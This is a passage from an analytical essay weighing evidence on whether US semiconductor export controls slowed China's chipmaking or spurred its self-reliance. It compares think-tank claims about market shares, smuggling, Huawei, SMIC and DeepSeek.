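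Huawei was also less independent than this account suggests. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC by the end of 2024, and describes this as a larger source of chips than China's own factories. Some of Huawei's progress therefore came from evading the controls.

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS have broader evidence. By their figures, Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market rose from no more than 15% before the controls to 35% in 2025. But Allen's figure for 2023, the first full year of the controls, is only 9.6%, and he cites another estimate of 15%. The controls may have taken time to raise the share, since factories test new tools for months before relying on them. The figures may also cover different things.

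The same CSIS authors say the 35% share beat a Made in China 2025 target of 30%. According to Allen, the roadmap's 30% target applied to equipment for making chips of 20 to 14 nanometres, and the target for older equipment was 50% by 2020. Since Shivakumar and his colleagues believe most of the gains were probably in older equipment, the 35% share does not show that toolmakers moved ahead of the original plan.

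They also cite a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. Market shares are a poor guide here, because the controls change them directly. If buyers would have bought 80 Nvidia chips and 20 Chinese ones, and the controls remove 60 of the Nvidia chips, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 50% even though buyers get no more Chinese chips. Shivakumar and his colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive data on the pace of localisation don't exist.

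ITIF president Daniel Castro makes the most recent version of the argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026). He points out that five years earlier, Nvidia dominated the Chinese market and developers wrote their software for its tools. Now Huawei is expanding its research and production, and more Chinese companies design for Chinese hardware. This comparison with China's past has the usual weaknesses, but the shift in software is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because an AI boom would normally have tied developers more closely to Nvidia, as it did elsewhere. The shift is probably the best evidence that the controls changed China's direction, although Beijing's instructions to buy Chinese chips also contributed.

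**The case that the controls slowed China.** In AI Frontiers' counterfactual, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if Washington had not persuaded the Dutch to block the sale. SMIC would probably have bought many more, Beijing would have paid for new factories, and SMIC might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies, expecting lower profits, would have invested less.

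Each step is reasonable, but they all have to happen. If there were independent 80% chances that SMIC could buy enough machines, that Beijing would pay for the factories and that SMIC's engineers would master the process, the chance of all three would be only 51%. AI Frontiers also cites an official American estimate that Huawei would make just 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Judging by Epoch AI's sales estimates, that was probably far too low. But Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so the broader claim that the controls held back Chinese chipmaking holds. According to AI Frontiers, though, the controls did not seriously affect the quality of Chinese AI models.

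Allen gives a reason to think Chinese factories would have progressed faster without the controls. They would have kept getting help from foreign toolmakers, which, besides supplying machines, could help Chinese customers plan and run advanced factories until October 2022. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes.

Falls in Chinese chip output are much weaker evidence. Production dropped 9.8% in 2022, but the October rules came more than nine months into that year. It dropped a further 17% in the first two months of 2023, when chipmakers in other countries were also facing weak demand.

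FDD argues that Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance and that the controls only made it harder to achieve. Some of its supporting evidence now looks wrong. FDD describes smuggled chips as arriving in small, irregular batches, but Epoch AI's estimates reach hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. FDD also says that DeepSeek's best-known models relied on rented chips or chips from before the controls, but DeepSeek trained on H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed. Allen's view that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in the early controls fits the facts better.

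FDD predicts that Chinese companies would stockpile American parts if Washington lifted the controls, and so catch up faster. When Washington approved sales of the H200, the companies wanted the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out. FDD was right that Beijing would refuse to depend on American suppliers, but that refusal prevented the stockpiling FDD feared.

### Would China have tried as hard anyway?

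Allen uses a thought experiment to defend the assumption that Beijing's effort didn't depend on the controls. If the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep supporting its own shipyards. The sales would give American companies more money for research, but nobody would expect that money to preserve America's lead.

The analogy is persuasive about the Chinese state but less so about Chinese companies. A navy is the only customer for nuclear submarines, and it does what the government wants. Tencent and Alibaba could choose between chips, and for years they chose Nvidia's. Allen himself accepts that American controls since 2018 made both the government and companies want Chinese equipment more, though he doubts that this was enough to speed up progress.

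The two sides disagree less about chipmaking tools than about chips. ITIF calls the AI chip controls counterproductive but supports restricting the most advanced tools because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". A ban on either chips or tools gives China a reason to make its own. But a company that can't buy from Nvidia can buy a worse chip from Huawei straight away, and that purchase pays for Huawei's next chip, while a factory that can't buy an extreme ultraviolet machine has no Chinese supplier. The Chinese prototype that Shivakumar and his colleagues describe reportedly uses parts from older ASML machines and has yet to replace them in production.

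Part of the dispute is about how much a delay is worth. Castro concedes that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept less capable technology, but expects a stronger competitor in the end. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also accepts that controls can delay China but denies that they can secure a lasting American lead. Even if both are right, supporters of the controls could also be right that a few years' delay was worth having. Knowing what China would have done without the controls wouldn't settle that question, because the value of the delay depends on what the United States does with the time.

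Lifting the controls now might not reverse their effects. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that selling chips to China would help keep America in the lead. But Castro notes that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington loosens the rules, and the Stimson Center expects China to keep replacing Western technology even if the controls end. Critics could therefore be right that the controls were a mistake in 2022, even if lifting them now wouldn't undo it. Supporters, meanwhile, can't use Beijing's refusal of Nvidia chips in 2026 to prove that it would have refused them without the controls, because the controls may have led to that refusal.
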